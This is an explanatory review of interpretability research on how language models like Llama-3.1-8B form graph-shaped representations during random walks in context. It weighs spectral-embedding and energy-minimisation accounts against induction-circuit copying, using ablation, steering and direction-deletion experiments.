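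The geometry does not always remain stable once it has formed. Lepori and colleagues generally found that, in Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 models, energy fell and distance correlation rose with more context. But in OLMo-2-13b, the representation of a 16-word line formed quickly and collapsed much later in the text. In the smallest Gemma model they tested, the measures were erratic on a 5-by-5 grid, although distance correlation did keep rising. A measurement at a single context length could therefore come before, during or after such a model's best match. For their later tests, Lepori and colleagues chose the context lengths with the highest distance correlation in the late layers. This suits a test of whether models can use a good representation, but it doesn't show how good the representation usually is.

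### When the words already have an order

Unrelated words have few learned relationships that could compete with the graph. Earlier research had found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle in their activations. To see what happens when the graph competes with this arrangement, Park and colleagues placed the seven days on a ring in a scrambled order and gave Llama random pairs of neighbours from it.

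At layer 21, the familiar circle still occupied the first two principal components, and when the researchers drew the new links on that plot, the links formed a star across the circle. The new ring appeared in the third and fourth components. Seven points vary in only six independent directions, so these four components cover most of them. Even so, there are 360 ways to order seven words around a circle (ignoring direction), so the right order is unlikely to have appeared by chance.

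The researchers also computed the energy separately for the two pairs of components, and it fell in the third and fourth. The model's predictions followed the calendar at first but quickly stopped doing so. With enough pairs in the context, they mostly followed the new ring, even though the calendar was still the largest pattern in the activations.

PCA ranks directions by variance, and the pattern with the most variance need not be the one relevant to the task. A researcher who had plotted only the first two components would have concluded that the model had not learned the new ring. The problem is not confined to weekdays, since in Llama-3.2-1B the ring of unrelated words was in the second and third components. The opposite risk is that anyone who searches through enough pairs of components and enough layers will eventually find something resembling the graph.

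### Why PCA draws the graph

Park and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation for why the plots resemble the graph. Suppose we give each node a number x_i, scaled so that the squares add up to 1, and choose the numbers to minimize the energy Σ(x_i − x_j)² over the links. Giving every node the same number brings the energy to zero but doesn't distinguish the nodes. The best choice at right angles to that one changes as gradually as possible between linked nodes. We call it z⁽²⁾, and the next best z⁽³⁾.

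Using z⁽²⁾ and z⁽³⁾ as the nodes' horizontal and vertical positions gives a spectral embedding, a standard way of drawing a graph. In this drawing, a ring appears as a circle and a square grid as a slightly distorted grid. The vectors z⁽ᵏ⁾ are eigenvectors of the graph Laplacian L = D − A, where A is the matrix of links and D has each node's number of neighbours on its diagonal.

The theorem in the paper is about activations that minimise the energy. Left alone, the minimum would be total collapse, so the theorem forbids it by requiring the activations to keep a certain amount of variation in several independent directions. Any set of class means H can be split into perpendicular patterns u_k of size σ_k, and the energy is then

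E(H) = Σ σ_k² E(u_k).

This is smallest when every σ_k takes the smallest size allowed and the largest of those sizes goes to the pattern with the least energy. That is the constant pattern, which PCA removes when it centres the data. The two patterns with the next-lowest energy, z⁽²⁾ and z⁽³⁾, become the first two principal components. So if a model minimises the energy under these conditions, its PCA plot must be the spectral embedding.

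For the same mathematical reason, a plot can show the graph's shape only if the graph is connected. If the graph is in separate pieces, some zero-energy patterns give every word in a piece the same number. These patterns come first in the PCA, so the plot shows which piece each word belongs to instead of the graph's shape.

Park and colleagues compared Llama's principal components with the theory's predictions using the cosine, which is 1 for identical patterns. It was about 0.95 for both components on the grid, 0.94 and 0.93 on the ring, and about 0.75 for both on the honeycomb. Unrelated patterns on graphs of this size would typically score between 0.15 and 0.27, so all of these are far above chance. The honeycomb match is much looser than 0.75 suggests, though, because the shared variance is the squared cosine, or only about 56%. On a square grid or a ring, z⁽²⁾ and z⁽³⁾ have the same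 energy, so any rotation of the pair would fit the theory equally well. Comparing the whole plane therefore makes more sense than comparing one component at a time.

The theory also predicts the uneven grids. On a 4-by-4 grid, the spectral embedding places the four columns at positions proportional to 0.92, 0.38, −0.38 and −0.92, so the middle gap is about 1.4 times as wide as the side gaps. This calculation ignores how often the walk visits each word, so visit frequency is not needed to explain the wider middle, though it may add to the effect.

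The theorem shows that minimising the energy produces a spectral picture, but a spectral picture does not show that the model is minimising anything. PCA produces one whenever the gradual patterns have somewhat more variance than the others, even if the energy is far from its minimum. The faint map, for example, appears as a perfect grid in the plot, although its energy is 0.19 and the minimum is 0.037. In a more realistic example, the induction-circuits study took random vectors, added to each the average of its neighbours' vectors, and got a clear grid after that single step. Park and colleagues present energy minimisation as a hypothesis. Their evidence is that the energy falls as the context grows, which is compatible with either an optimisation process inside the model or simple averaging.

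### Does the map stay in the same place?

A model might encode each word's position along the same two directions, one for rows and one for columns, whatever the words are. The PCA planes from different walks would then coincide.

jackransome tested this in Llama-3.1-8B by comparing the planes from ten repeats of the experiment. The measure was chordal distance, which is 0 for identical planes and about 1.41 for two random planes in a space this large. With the same words in the same places, the planes were very similar from walk to walk. With new words in new places, they were barely related. jackransome had expected this, on the grounds that the model builds the map by modifying the vectors of the words themselves.

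Surprisingly, the planes were barely aligned when the same words were moved to new places in the graph. They should have stayed the same if only the words mattered. jackransome suggests that each word's position depends on its neighbours' vectors, because attention heads mix them into the word's own vector. That explanation fits the result, which makes it harder to see the plotted plane as a reusable map.

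It does not rule out a reusable map elsewhere in the activations. The direction of a principal component depends on all the variance along it, most of which may come from the individual words. If the 5% in the faint-map example always lay in the same two directions while the words were rearranged, the model would be using the same coordinates every time. The PCA planes would still be about 1.3 apart on average, not far below the 1.41 for unrelated planes. Finding such a map requires a method that detects what many arrangements have in common, such as a probe fitted to all of them.

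Matsutani and colleagues score the overlap between the planes that their probes find, from 0 for perpendicular planes to 1 for identical ones. They use this score to show that the readable directions change when worked examples come before the walk. A probe fitted to one kind of prompt can therefore fail on another even if the activations still represent the graph.

### The path through the activations

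Class means discard the order of the words. Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, kept the order and measured the activations' path from one token to the next. They used Gemma-2-27B and random walks on a 6-by-6 grid of words, with up to 1,024 tokens of context. At each point they measured the angle between one step in activation space and the next, where 0° means a straight path. They compared the average angle in each layer with that in the first layer.

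To test the effect of context, researchers inserted short walks of five words near the start or the end of the text. The activations followed straighter paths near the end, by about three quarters of a standard deviation in the middle layers. These paths also varied in fewer dimensions and stretched further along a single direction. Across five context lengths, straightness correlated at 0.99 with the scores the model gave to valid neighbours, and at 0.87 with the gap between those scores and the scores for other words. Measures that all rise with context will correlate highly across five points almost regardless of the reason, so these figures add little to the finding that paths are straighter with more context.

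A map would produce straighter paths. A path through the unrelated vectors of three different words turns by 120° on average. On a flat map, a walk in the middle of the grid that does not double back goes straight a third of the time and otherwise turns 90°, so its average turn is 60°. But blending could also straighten the paths. If each token's vector contained half of the preceding token's, the average turn would fall to about 100° without a map. To explain on its own why the paths get straighter as the context grows, the blending would have to increase too.

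Hosseini and colleagues tried to rule out copying by including the test walk once near the start of a long context. This barely changed the scores or the straightness, and they conclude that the model does not rely only on copying. However, the test is weak evidence against copying pairs of words. They made sure that no run of four words from the test walk appeared in the ordinary context, but the individual pairs did appear there. A 6-by-6 grid has 120 one-way steps, so each step occurs eight or nine times on average in a walk of about 1,000 words, and one more occurrence would hardly help a model that copies pairs.

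Straightening also depended on the task. It increased with context in ordinary prose and in grid walks. But when the model learned from examples to name a country's capital, the path through the answer did not get straighter, even though the researchers counted only correct answers. The path through the formatting between question and answer did straighten steadily with each example. Straightening therefore seems to track how predictably a text continues, and a model can learn a new task from its context without the path through its answers getting straighter.

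## Checking whether copying heads explain both results

Park and colleagues concluded that the rearranged activations allow a model to trace the graph. In 2026, Arditi offered a simpler explanation in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*. On this view, a copying circuit found in many language models makes the predictions, and one part of that circuit creates a grid pattern in the activations as a by-product.

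### How an induction circuit copies

An induction circuit combines two kinds of attention head in different layers. The standard account is *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) by Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, who had first found the circuit in two-layer models.

Take the walk "apple bird milk sand apple", which goes once around the square in the top left corner of the grid. In an early layer, a previous-token head copies each word into the activation of the word after it:

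| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word | apple | bird | milk | sand | apple |
| Copy of the preceding word | none | apple | bird | milk | sand |

In a later layer, an induction head at the second "apple" compares the current word with these copies. The copy stored at "bird" matches, so the head attends to "bird" and raises the probability that "bird" comes next.

That prediction must be valid, because "bird" came straight after "apple" in the walk and the walk only moves between neighbours. If the walk later goes from "apple" to "sand", the next "apple" will have two matches, and the circuit can divide the probability between them. A circuit that weighted all matches equally would predict each successor in proportion to how often it had occurred. Over a long walk, those proportions approach an even split among the neighbours, which is the best possible prediction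 when the next step is random. Perfect copying would therefore reach an accuracy close to 1 without any map.

Strict copying cannot predict a step that the walk has not yet taken. But Olsson and colleagues suspect that large models also have a looser version of the circuit, which matches words that are merely similar. In their example, the head translates a sentence by matching each word to its counterpart in the other language. Loose matching could sometimes predict an unseen step in a grid. "Bird" and "sand" share two neighbours, "apple" and "milk". If the model treated "bird" and "sand" as similar, a past step from "bird" to "apple" would make "apple" more likely after "sand". A correct prediction on an unseen link would therefore not rule out every kind of copying.

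Olsson and colleagues rated their evidence for large models as mostly correlational. They had removed heads and measured the effect only in smaller models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how language models work internally, describes the mechanism as following the same principle in models with more layers but being more complex. Arditi's experiments are useful partly because they intervene on a model with eight billion parameters.

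### Finding the heads and removing them

Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, 1,024 in total. To find the heads that copy, Arditi gave the model 32 random tokens followed by the same 32 tokens. Random tokens have no familiar order, so the model can predict the second half only from the first. A head's induction score is the average attention it gives, from each token in the second half, to the token that followed the same token in the first half. Its previous-token score is the average attention it gives from each token to the one just before it. Arditi averaged both scores over 32 such sequences and ranked all the heads by each score. A head that spread its attention evenly over the text so far would have an induction score of about 0.02 and a previous-token score of about 0.06.

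These scores measure where a head attends, not what it does with the information. Olsson and colleagues' definition also requires an induction head to make the copied token more likely, which Arditi's score does not check. Some of the top 32 heads may therefore copy little, and some heads outside the top 32 may copy a fair amount.

Arditi then set the output of selected heads to zero (zero ablation) and measured rule-following accuracy. As a control, Arditi zero-ablated 32 random heads from outside the top 32 on either list, and repeated this with four different sets.

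| Heads removed | Approximate accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 0.90 |
| 32 random heads | 0.85 |
| Top 4 induction heads | 0.60 |
| Top 32 induction heads | 0.40 |
| Top 2 previous-token heads | Below 0.60 |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | 0.30 |

The intact model scores about 0.70 above the 0.20 expected from uniform guessing. Removing the top 32 induction heads, about 3% of all heads, eliminates roughly 70% of that gain, and removing the top 32 previous-token heads eliminates about 85%. Removing the random heads eliminates only about 7%. This is strong evidence that Llama needs its induction and previous-token heads to do the task well.

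Removing the copying heads can show that Llama depends on them, but not that they are all it needs, because the rest of the model may be just as necessary. Arditi's conference abstract nevertheless states that induction circuits can "fully" explain performance, and the longer post is only slightly more cautious. One way to test whether the copying heads are sufficient would be to disable nearly everything else and see whether accuracy stays near 0.90. Another would be to compare Llama's predictions, word by word, with those of an explicit copying rule.

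Even with the top 32 induction heads removed, accuracy rose as the walk got longer. Weaker induction heads could explain this, since the scores form a continuum and the cut-off at 32 is arbitrary. Another mechanism could also be responsible, such as function-vector heads, which carry a compact summary of the task that a prompt demonstrates. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* removed these heads too. In ordinary text, the damage largely levelled off after the early tokens, unlike the damage from removing copying heads, so function-vector heads are not an obvious source of an improvement that continues for hundreds of words.

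When Arditi removed the previous-token heads, accuracy stopped improving with longer context. This is expected from the circuit's design, because without a copy of the preceding word at each position, an induction head has nothing to match against, however long the text is.

*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) tested the same dependence in three other models by removing eight or nine previous-token heads and measuring how often the model correctly continued a repeated random sequence. In Pythia 1B the rate fell from 4.05% to zero, compared with 4.40% after removing random heads. In OLMo 1B it fell from 1.00% to zero. In OLMoE it fell from 4.80% to 0.30%, but removing random heads also cut it to 1.30%, so much of the fall may have had nothing to do with copying. The results fit the two-part circuit, but all three models were so poor at this test to begin with that they had little performance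 to lose.

### Side effects of removing a head

Setting a head's output to zero stops it from copying, but also removes any constant amount the head normally adds to the residual stream. Later layers were trained with that amount present, so removing it may disrupt them in ways unrelated to copying. Mean ablation reduces this problem by replacing the head's output with its average. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) used mean ablation to compare the effects of removing 100 induction heads and 100 random heads in Llama-3.1-8B and other models, on a task of recalling items in order. Running the same comparison on graph walks would show how much of Arditi's drop comes from the loss of copying.

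The random control partly addresses the concern, because removing 32 arbitrary heads did little harm. A stricter control would match the heads by layer and by the size of their output, because damage to an early head can spread through every later layer, and a random sample may contain few early heads that matter as much. It would also help to test whether the damaged model can still predict ordinary English. If it can't, a low score on the grid would be much less informative.

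### The grid survives without induction heads

Arditi also plotted the class-mean activations at layer 26 after each ablation. The plot still resembled the grid without the top 32 induction heads, but its spatial arrangement broke down without the top 32 previous-token heads.

The surviving grid is the study's best evidence against the idea that the map drives the predictions. If later layers could read a word's neighbours from the map, an intact map should have kept accuracy high. Instead, accuracy fell to about 0.40, the score a model would get using only the grid's chessboard colouring. The plot still contained far more information than that, but the model evidently made little use of it.

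The model might still use the map if the induction heads read it. Removing the heads would then leave the map in place but stop it from affecting the output. Arditi's experiment cannot exclude this explanation, which is fairly close to Arditi's own. In Arditi's account, the induction heads depend on copies of the preceding words, and those same copies create the grid pattern. The two accounts differ over whether the arrangement as a whole matters or only the individual copies. Settling that requires changing the arrangement directly.

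The collapse in accuracy after removing previous-token heads is less informative about cause. Removing these heads damages both the copying circuit and the map, so we would expect accuracy to drop whichever one makes the predictions.

Arditi judged the arrangements from plots and did not report the Dirichlet energy or distance correlation. As in the faint-map example, the map could have become much weaker without a visible change. It could also have disappeared from the plot because another pattern grew larger, even if it was still readable in other directions.

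### How mixing neighbours produces a map

Previous-token heads can blend a word's average activation with those of its neighbours. The blend weights each neighbour equally, although the walk visits some more often than others. A word in the middle of the grid appears twice as often as a corner word, but the walk has twice as many words to choose from when it leaves. Each neighbour of "apple" therefore precedes it equally often in the long run.

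Arditi built a small model of this process. Each word i starts with a random vector e_i of 4,096 numbers, and one step of mixing adds the average of its neighbours' vectors:

ẽ_i = e_i + average of e_j over all neighbours j of i.

As described earlier, this one step turns random vectors into a clear grid. The mathematical reason is simple. Let P be the transition matrix of the walk, whose entry P_ij is the probability of stepping from word i to word j. If the vectors are the rows of a matrix E, then mixing is the multiplication

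Ẽ = (I + P)E,

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves E unchanged. Multiplying by P replaces each word's vector with the average over its neighbours. Suppose a pattern assigns similar numbers to neighbouring words. Averaging hardly changes it, so adding the average nearly doubles it. If neighbouring words have opposite numbers, the average cancels the original and the pattern disappears. Mixing therefore strengthens the smooth patterns relative to the rough ones, and PCA puts the smoothest first. As with the spectral embeddings described earlier, these are the patterns that draw the graph.

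On a ring the calculation can be done exactly, because the patterns are waves. A wave that rises and falls k times around a ring of n words has the property that the average of a word's two neighbours is cos(360°k/n) times the word's own value. Mixing therefore multiplies the wave by 1 + cos(360°k/n), and its variance by the square of that. If the vectors have very many dimensions, random ones contain each pattern in nearly equal amounts. With ten words, this gives:

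| Cycles around the ring | Number of patterns | Multiplier | Share of variance before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.81 | 22% | 60% |
| 2 | 2 | 1.31 | 22% | 31% |
| 3 | 2 | 0.69 | 22% | 9% |
| 4 | 2 | 0.19 | 22% | 1% |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 11% | 0% |

The table leaves out the constant pattern, which PCA removes. The two patterns with one cycle are the horizontal and vertical positions on a circle. After one mixing step, they account for about 60% of the variance, and the plot shows a ring.

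The energy falls as well. If the random vectors have length 1, every pair of words begins at a squared distance of 2. The squared distances sum to 20 over the ten linked pairs and to 90 over all 45 pairs, so the normalised energy is 20/90, or 0.22. Mixing brings linked words to a squared distance of 1, words two steps apart, which share a neighbour, to 2.5, and all other pairs to 3. The sums become 10 and 110, and the energy falls to 0.09. The lowest possible value for this ring is 0.04, so one round of mixing produces most of the possible drop from the chance level.

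The same calculation for the 4-by-4 grid raises the share of the first two components from 13% to 37% and lowers the energy from 0.20 to 0.11. Therefore, neither a recognisable plot nor a low energy shows that the model has computed positions on a grid.

Even slight mixing is enough for a plot to show the ring. If each word on the ring receives only a tenth of its neighbours' average, the one-cycle patterns' share of the variance rises only from 22% to 26%, but with enough dimensions they still rank first.

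Park and colleagues' 10-word ring came from random pairs, so only half of the words followed a neighbour. The unrelated words before the other half add the same average to every word, so they cancel out, and the mixing is half as strong. The first two components then explain 44% of the variance, and the energy is 0.14. Mixing can therefore produce a ring from pairs too, but the ring should be fainter than one from a continuous walk. A computed map doesn't require that difference, so comparing walks with pairs would be an easy way to test the mixing account.

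Arditi looked for signs of mixing in Llama itself by plotting the last 200 activations of a walk individually instead of averaging them. Activations for the same word formed separate clusters according to the word before it. For example, "plane" and "math" were neighbours in Arditi's arrangement, and the activations for "math" after "plane" tended to lie between the two words' average positions. A map that recorded only the current word's place would not produce such clusters. The result confirms that the activations contain a trace of the preceding word, which shifts them in the direction the mixing account requires. It does not show how much of the grid would remain without that trace.

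### What the mixing model leaves out

In the small model, each word receives an exact copy of its neighbours' vectors, but real heads transform what they copy. A single head in Llama-3.1-8B can pass on at most 128 of a vector's 4,096 dimensions, so it cannot copy the whole vector, and it may write the result in quite different directions.

Suppose the copied trace is always at right angles to the words' own vectors, which would help an induction head tell the preceding word from the current one. On the 10-word ring, linked words would then be at a squared distance of 3, the same as most other pairs, and only words two steps apart would be closer. The energy would be 0.23, slightly worse than chance. The largest principal component would alternate between adjacent words, and the plot would not show a ring.

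The mixing account therefore needs some overlap, though not much, between the trace of a word and that word's own vector. If the trace is as long as the original vector, a cosine of about 0.1 is enough to make the one-cycle patterns the largest again. One could measure this overlap for Llama's previous-token heads, and a value near zero would be a serious problem for the account. Arditi acknowledges that the heads transform what they copy but does not report the overlap.

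The timing is harder to explain, because previous-token heads work from the start of a text, yet the grid becomes clear only after many words. Park and colleagues pooled 16 prompts and already had about 50 activations per word after 50 tokens, so having too few to average cannot explain the delay in their plots. Something else must change as the context grows. The mixing may get stronger, or other differences between the words may fade.

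Induction heads could contribute more as the walk gets longer. They copy into a word's activation the words that followed it earlier, which are also its neighbours. With a longer walk, the copied blend gets closer to an even average of those neighbours. But the grid was still visible without the top 32 induction heads, so they cannot be the only source.

The study also covers only one model and one shape of graph, although *Belief or Circuitry?* reports that jackransome replicated the findings and extended the analysis to other graphs. Matsutani and colleagues' walks have commas between the words. Copying only the comma before each word would create no map, but their probes still recovered the graph, so one round of copying from the preceding token is not enough to explain their result. The information may travel in two steps, from the word to the comma and from the comma to the next word,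 or some heads may skip punctuation.

### A theory of smoothing over many layers

Before Arditi's study appeared, *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations* (Yang, Tanaka and Hu, 2025) had worked out a fuller version of the mixing idea. Yang and Tanaka also helped write the graph-tracing paper, so their theory in effect revises that paper's explanation.

The theory assumes that each layer's attention is a combination of four kinds: attention from a word to its own earlier occurrences, to earlier occurrences of its graph neighbours, to all words alike, and to the first token of the text. It also assumes that the first three kinds spread over the eligible words roughly in proportion to how often those words have appeared.

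Under these assumptions, the activations of a word settle down as the text gets longer. At each layer, every occurrence of "apple" approaches one fixed vector, with an error that shrinks roughly as one over the square root of its position in the text. The next layer then turns the vector z_x of word x into

z′_x = a·z_x + b·(average of z_y over the neighbours y of x) + c.

Here a and b are the amounts of attention to the word itself and to its neighbours, and the average gives more weight to neighbours that the walk visits often. The vector c comes from the other two kinds of attention and is the same for every word, so it does not affect the plot. The researchers then let each layer also transform each vector separately, as long as this does not distort the patterns too much.

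Their main theorem is that if the smooth patterns grow enough faster than the rough ones at each layer, the rough patterns become negligible in a long enough text and a deep enough model. The simplest version leaves out the residual connection, which adds a layer's input to its output. Including it replaces a with 1 + a, which slows the smoothing but doesn't prevent it. The formula then closely resembles Arditi's I + P, applied once per layer.

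Even weak mixing has a large effect when many layers repeat it. Suppose a and b are both 0.1 on the 10-word ring. One layer multiplies the one-cycle patterns by 1.18 and the two-cycle patterns by 1.13. After 32 layers, the two-cycle patterns have shrunk by about three quarters relative to the one-cycle patterns.

Yang and colleagues use the theory to argue against energy minimisation as the underlying cause. That hypothesis does not explain why a model would minimise the energy, or why the model stops well above zero when zero-energy solutions are easy to find. Smoothing explains both, since it weakens the rough patterns, which contribute most of the energy, and preserves the smooth ones. In Llama-3.1-8B, the overall energy, adjusted for the size of the activations, fell from layer to layer, while the energy in the two smoothest patterns rose.

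They also revise Park and colleagues' explanation for the grid's wide middle. In their account, frequent visits to the middle widen it by changing the weights in the neighbour average, so the model in effect works with a reweighted graph. But the ordinary spectral embedding already has a wider middle, so the reweighting is at most part of the explanation.

The theory helps somewhat to explain why the grid appears late, because activations early in a text have not yet settled. But an error that shrinks as the inverse square root of the position is only about five times smaller after 1,400 words than after 50. That suggests gradual improvement and gives no particular reason to expect a sudden one.

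The theory is also supposed to explain how the context suppresses a word's ordinary meaning, by smoothing away any part of that meaning that does not fit the graph. This works for unrelated words. But in Park and colleagues' experiment with the days of the week, the calendar circle remained the largest pattern at layer 21. Neighbours on the new ring were far apart on the calendar circle, so smoothing should have weakened the circle more than the new ring. Either Llama had too few layers to get near the theoretical limit, or something kept restoring the calendar circle.

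#### Do real attention heads fit the assumptions?

Yang and colleagues assume the four kinds of attention, rather than deriving them from the model, and then check them. In Llama-3.1-8B, more than 72% of all attention went to a word's own occurrences, its graph neighbours or the first token of the text.

This figure is less impressive than it looks, because on the 4-by-4 grid a head that spread its attention evenly over a long walk would already put about 28% on the current word and its neighbours. Language models also tend to direct a lot of attention to the first token, and that attention does not smooth the activations. A better test would compare the share of attention that goes to neighbours with the share they would get if attention were even.

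Previous-token heads only partly fit the theory. They always attend to a graph neighbour, so their attention counts towards the 72%. But they attend to one neighbour at a time, whereas the theorem requires attention to all neighbours in proportion to their frequency. Induction heads come closest to this requirement, and Yang and colleagues describe their assumption as a generalisation of induction heads.

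Arditi's ablations are therefore a problem for the theory. If induction-like attention did most of the smoothing, removing the strongest induction heads should have damaged the grid, but it did not. Perhaps enough other heads attend to neighbours to preserve the grid, even though they don't score highly on repeated random tokens. One could test this by removing the heads that attend most to graph neighbours during a walk, not counting attention to the immediately preceding word.

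Yang and colleagues also tested a prediction about errors in the walk by replacing the next word with a random one, with a probability of 1% at each step. After a long enough context, almost all of Llama's predictions were valid steps, even though the walk still contained errors. They take this as support for smoothing, which suppresses irregular links. But copying predicts the same result. Each true neighbour follows a word many times and a false successor only occasionally, so a circuit that favours the most common successor will also mostly predict valid steps.

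## Changing the geometry to see whether predictions change

Removing an attention head stops everything the head does, so Arditi's ablations could not fully separate the grid pattern from the copying that goes with it. A more direct test keeps the heads and changes the pattern itself.

A pattern can be easy for a researcher to read and still have no effect on the model. Later layers take input from the residual stream through their own matrices. If a component computes Wh from an activation h, adding a vector v gives Wh + Wv, so the result doesn't change if Wv is zero. Each attention head in Llama-3.1-8B compares tokens through a projection with 128 dimensions, so at least 3,968 of the 4,096 dimensions make no difference to that comparison. A researcher's readout can still use those dimensions. A grid that no later component uses would be inert, in Lepori and colleagues' sense of the word.

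Researchers can overwrite an activation to test whether it is sufficient to produce an answer, or delete part of it to test whether the model needs that part, as *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) explains. They have done both on graph walks, and both changed the model's predictions, but it is much harder to tell what information the interventions changed.

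### Moving a word to another place

Park and colleagues tried to make Llama answer as if the walk had reached a different word. They took the activation h of the last word and the average activation h̄_j of a target word j over the most recent 200 tokens. They treated the first two principal components as the word's coordinates, and changed h so that these two coordinates matched the target's:

h′ = h + Σ [u_k · (h̄_j − h)] u_k, summed over k = 1 and 2.

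Here u_k is the direction of the k-th component, and the term in brackets is the distance the activation has to move along it. The part of the activation at right angles to both directions stays the same. If the walk is at "apple" and the target is "rock", a successful move makes the model predict "box" or "phone".

The researchers used 1,000 random contexts and tried each of the other words in the graph as the target, which makes 15,000 cases on a 16-word grid. The table gives Hit@1, scored against the target's neighbours.

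| Change to the activation | Ring | Grid | Honeycomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two components matched | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| Three components matched | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.42 |
| None | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| Random vector | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.06 |

The score is above zero even without a change, because words two steps apart share neighbours. On the 4-by-4 grid, a model that always predicted a random neighbour of the real current word would be right for about 14% of targets. Against that baseline, 57% is a large effect for a change in two of 4,096 directions. The total probability on the target's neighbours rose by a similar amount, from 0.16 to 0.55.

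(For the honeycomb, the published table seems to swap the other two scores. With two components matched, it lists Hit@3 as 0.32 and the total probability as 0.69. No honeycomb word has more than three neighbours, so when the top three predictions all miss, the neighbours can hold at most half the probability. The average could then be no higher than 0.66.)

Park and colleagues conclude that the components have some causal role but do not fully explain the predictions. They call the method "rudimentary" and the experiment a proof of concept, and they suspect that other vectors carry richer information, for example about a word's neighbours.

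The random vector is a weak control. Sixteen class means differ in only fifteen directions, and a random vector in 4,096 dimensions has on average less than 0.4% of its squared length in those directions, so adding it barely changes what distinguishes one word from another. The control shows that an arbitrary push does not redirect the model, but not that the two components that show the grid are special. Testing that would require matching the fifth and sixth components instead, or pushing equally hard in a random direction within the space those fifteen directions span.

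### The word changes along with its place

A more serious problem is that words and places match one to one within a single arrangement. Moving an activation towards the average for "rock" therefore makes it more like both the place of "rock" and the word "rock".

A model that only copies would respond to the second change. If the activation at "apple" now resembles "rock", an induction head will find the earlier occurrences of "rock" and retrieve "box" and "phone". A model that used a map to track its position would give the same answers. Matching all fifteen components would amount to replacing "apple" with "rock", and the model would then continue from "rock".

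The gain from the third component fits the copying account quite well. Two coordinates are enough to specify a place on a ring, so a model that used only those coordinates should gain little from a third, but Hit@1 rose from 0.61 to 0.77. If the components instead encode the word's identity, matching each additional one should make the word more like the target. The result is not decisive, because a ring that bends out of its plane would also need a third coordinate.

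The plane cannot represent word identity alone, because jackransome found that it changes when the same words move to new places. But Arditi's plots of individual activations showed that the plane also contains traces of the preceding word, and these traces change with the arrangement too. An induction circuit relies on both word identity and the preceding word.

The interpretation also depends on the layer. In a late layer, the activation already contains much of the model's next prediction. The average activation for "rock" there includes whatever the model usually predicts after "rock", so moving an activation towards that average may insert that prediction directly. An effect that appeared only in late layers would be poor evidence that the model computes its prediction from a position in the geometry.

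### Steering along a curved surface

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) ran a more elaborate version of the moving experiment, using walks on a 5-by-5 grid and on a 9-by-9 cylinder. For each graph, they averaged the last word's activation by its place on the graph, then fitted a smooth two-dimensional surface through the averages. They fitted a similar surface through the model's average predictions.

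They then replaced the last word's activation with a series of points leading from one word's average to another's, either along the surface or in a straight line. When the points followed the surface, the predictions passed smoothly through the words in between. Moving horizontally left the vertical position almost unchanged, and vice versa. When the points followed the straight line, the predictions jumped from the starting word to the final one, which the researchers call "teleportation".

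The jump counts against the simplest kind of map, in which the model reads its position from two flat coordinates. On such a map, the midpoint of a line between the two ends of a row would lie near the middle of the row, and the predictions would pass through the words there. Wurgaft and colleagues attribute the jump to the surface's curvature. They describe the grid's shape as roughly half a sphere, so a straight line leaves the surface and cuts through its interior. But a model with no map would also jump if it treated the words as separate items, because a point halfway between two of them would not resemble any third word.

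The smooth path is less informative than it looks, because it passes through the average activation of each word along it. Near the average for "bird", the activation is almost the same as for an ordinary "bird", so a copying model would predict the usual successors of "bird". The order of the words along the path also came from the researchers, who fitted the surface to the known grid. A useful control would be to shuffle the words' places on the grid and fit another surface through the same averages. If the predictions followed the shuffled order just as smoothly, the smoothness would not depend on the model's own geometry.

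The same problem affects the comparison of distances. For both graphs, distances along the activation surface correlated at 0.99 with distances along the prediction surface. Straight-line distances between activations correlated less well, at 0.90 for the grid and 0.81 for the cylinder. But both surfaces take their layout from the same graph. A path between distant words has to take many steps on either surface, so the two sets of distances would correlate strongly even if the averages were random points.

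These experiments show that replacing the last word's activation gives fine control over the model's predictions. But they don't separate a word's place from its identity, because the surface connects the averages of particular words.

### Deleting the plane

jackransome tested necessity by deleting the map's directions. Because the plane shifts slightly from one walk to the next, jackransome collected the first two components from ten walks over the same arrangement and ran PCA on those twenty directions. Three directions accounted for 93.3% of the variation among them. Removing these three from an activation means subtracting its component along each:

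h′ = h − Σ (u_k · h) u_k, summed over k = 1, 2 and 3.

On ten new prompts of 1,500 tokens, the intact model put 89.4% of its probability on valid neighbours. Removing the three directions lowered this to 69.5%, while removing three random directions instead gave 89.7%. Since an even guess scores about 20%, removing the three directions eliminated a little over a quarter of the model's advantage over guessing.

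jackransome concludes that the directions matter for the task but are not the only way the model solves it. Similar representations may exist in other directions, or the one in the plot may extend into further dimensions that the deletion left in place. For this reason, the remaining 69.5% cannot be taken as the share of the task that the model does without a map.

The twenty-point drop is ambiguous in the same way as Park and colleagues' result, because copying alone could produce a similar drop. The deleted directions are among those in which the words differ most, which would be true even if the grid came only from neighbour mixing. Deleting them would make the words less distinct, so an induction head would confuse the words more often.

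The random control does not help much here either, because three random directions contain on average only 0.07% of an activation's squared length. The experiment therefore compares removing a great deal of information about the words with removing almost none. All ten prompts also used the same arrangement of words, so the experiment does not show how much the drop varies between arrangements. The same question about identity arises for Matsutani and colleagues, who repeatedly remove the directions a probe finds.

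### Deleting the plane and the copying heads

jackransome then combined the deletion with the removal of attention heads. Removing the two strongest "copy heads" and the three directions together cost about as much as the two separate losses added up. jackransome inferred that something other than these two heads helps to build the pattern, and that the heads also contribute in some way that does not depend on it.

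Removing the top 32 copy heads reduced accuracy to 28%, and deleting the three directions as well reduced it to 20%, no better than chance.

From these results, jackransome argues that the geometry is a significant part of how the copying heads work. The heads produce most of the accuracy, and they create the geometry by mixing neighbouring words together. Deleting the geometry damages the predictions, so it cannot be a mere by-product. On this view, the heads contribute to the predictions partly through the geometry and partly in other ways.

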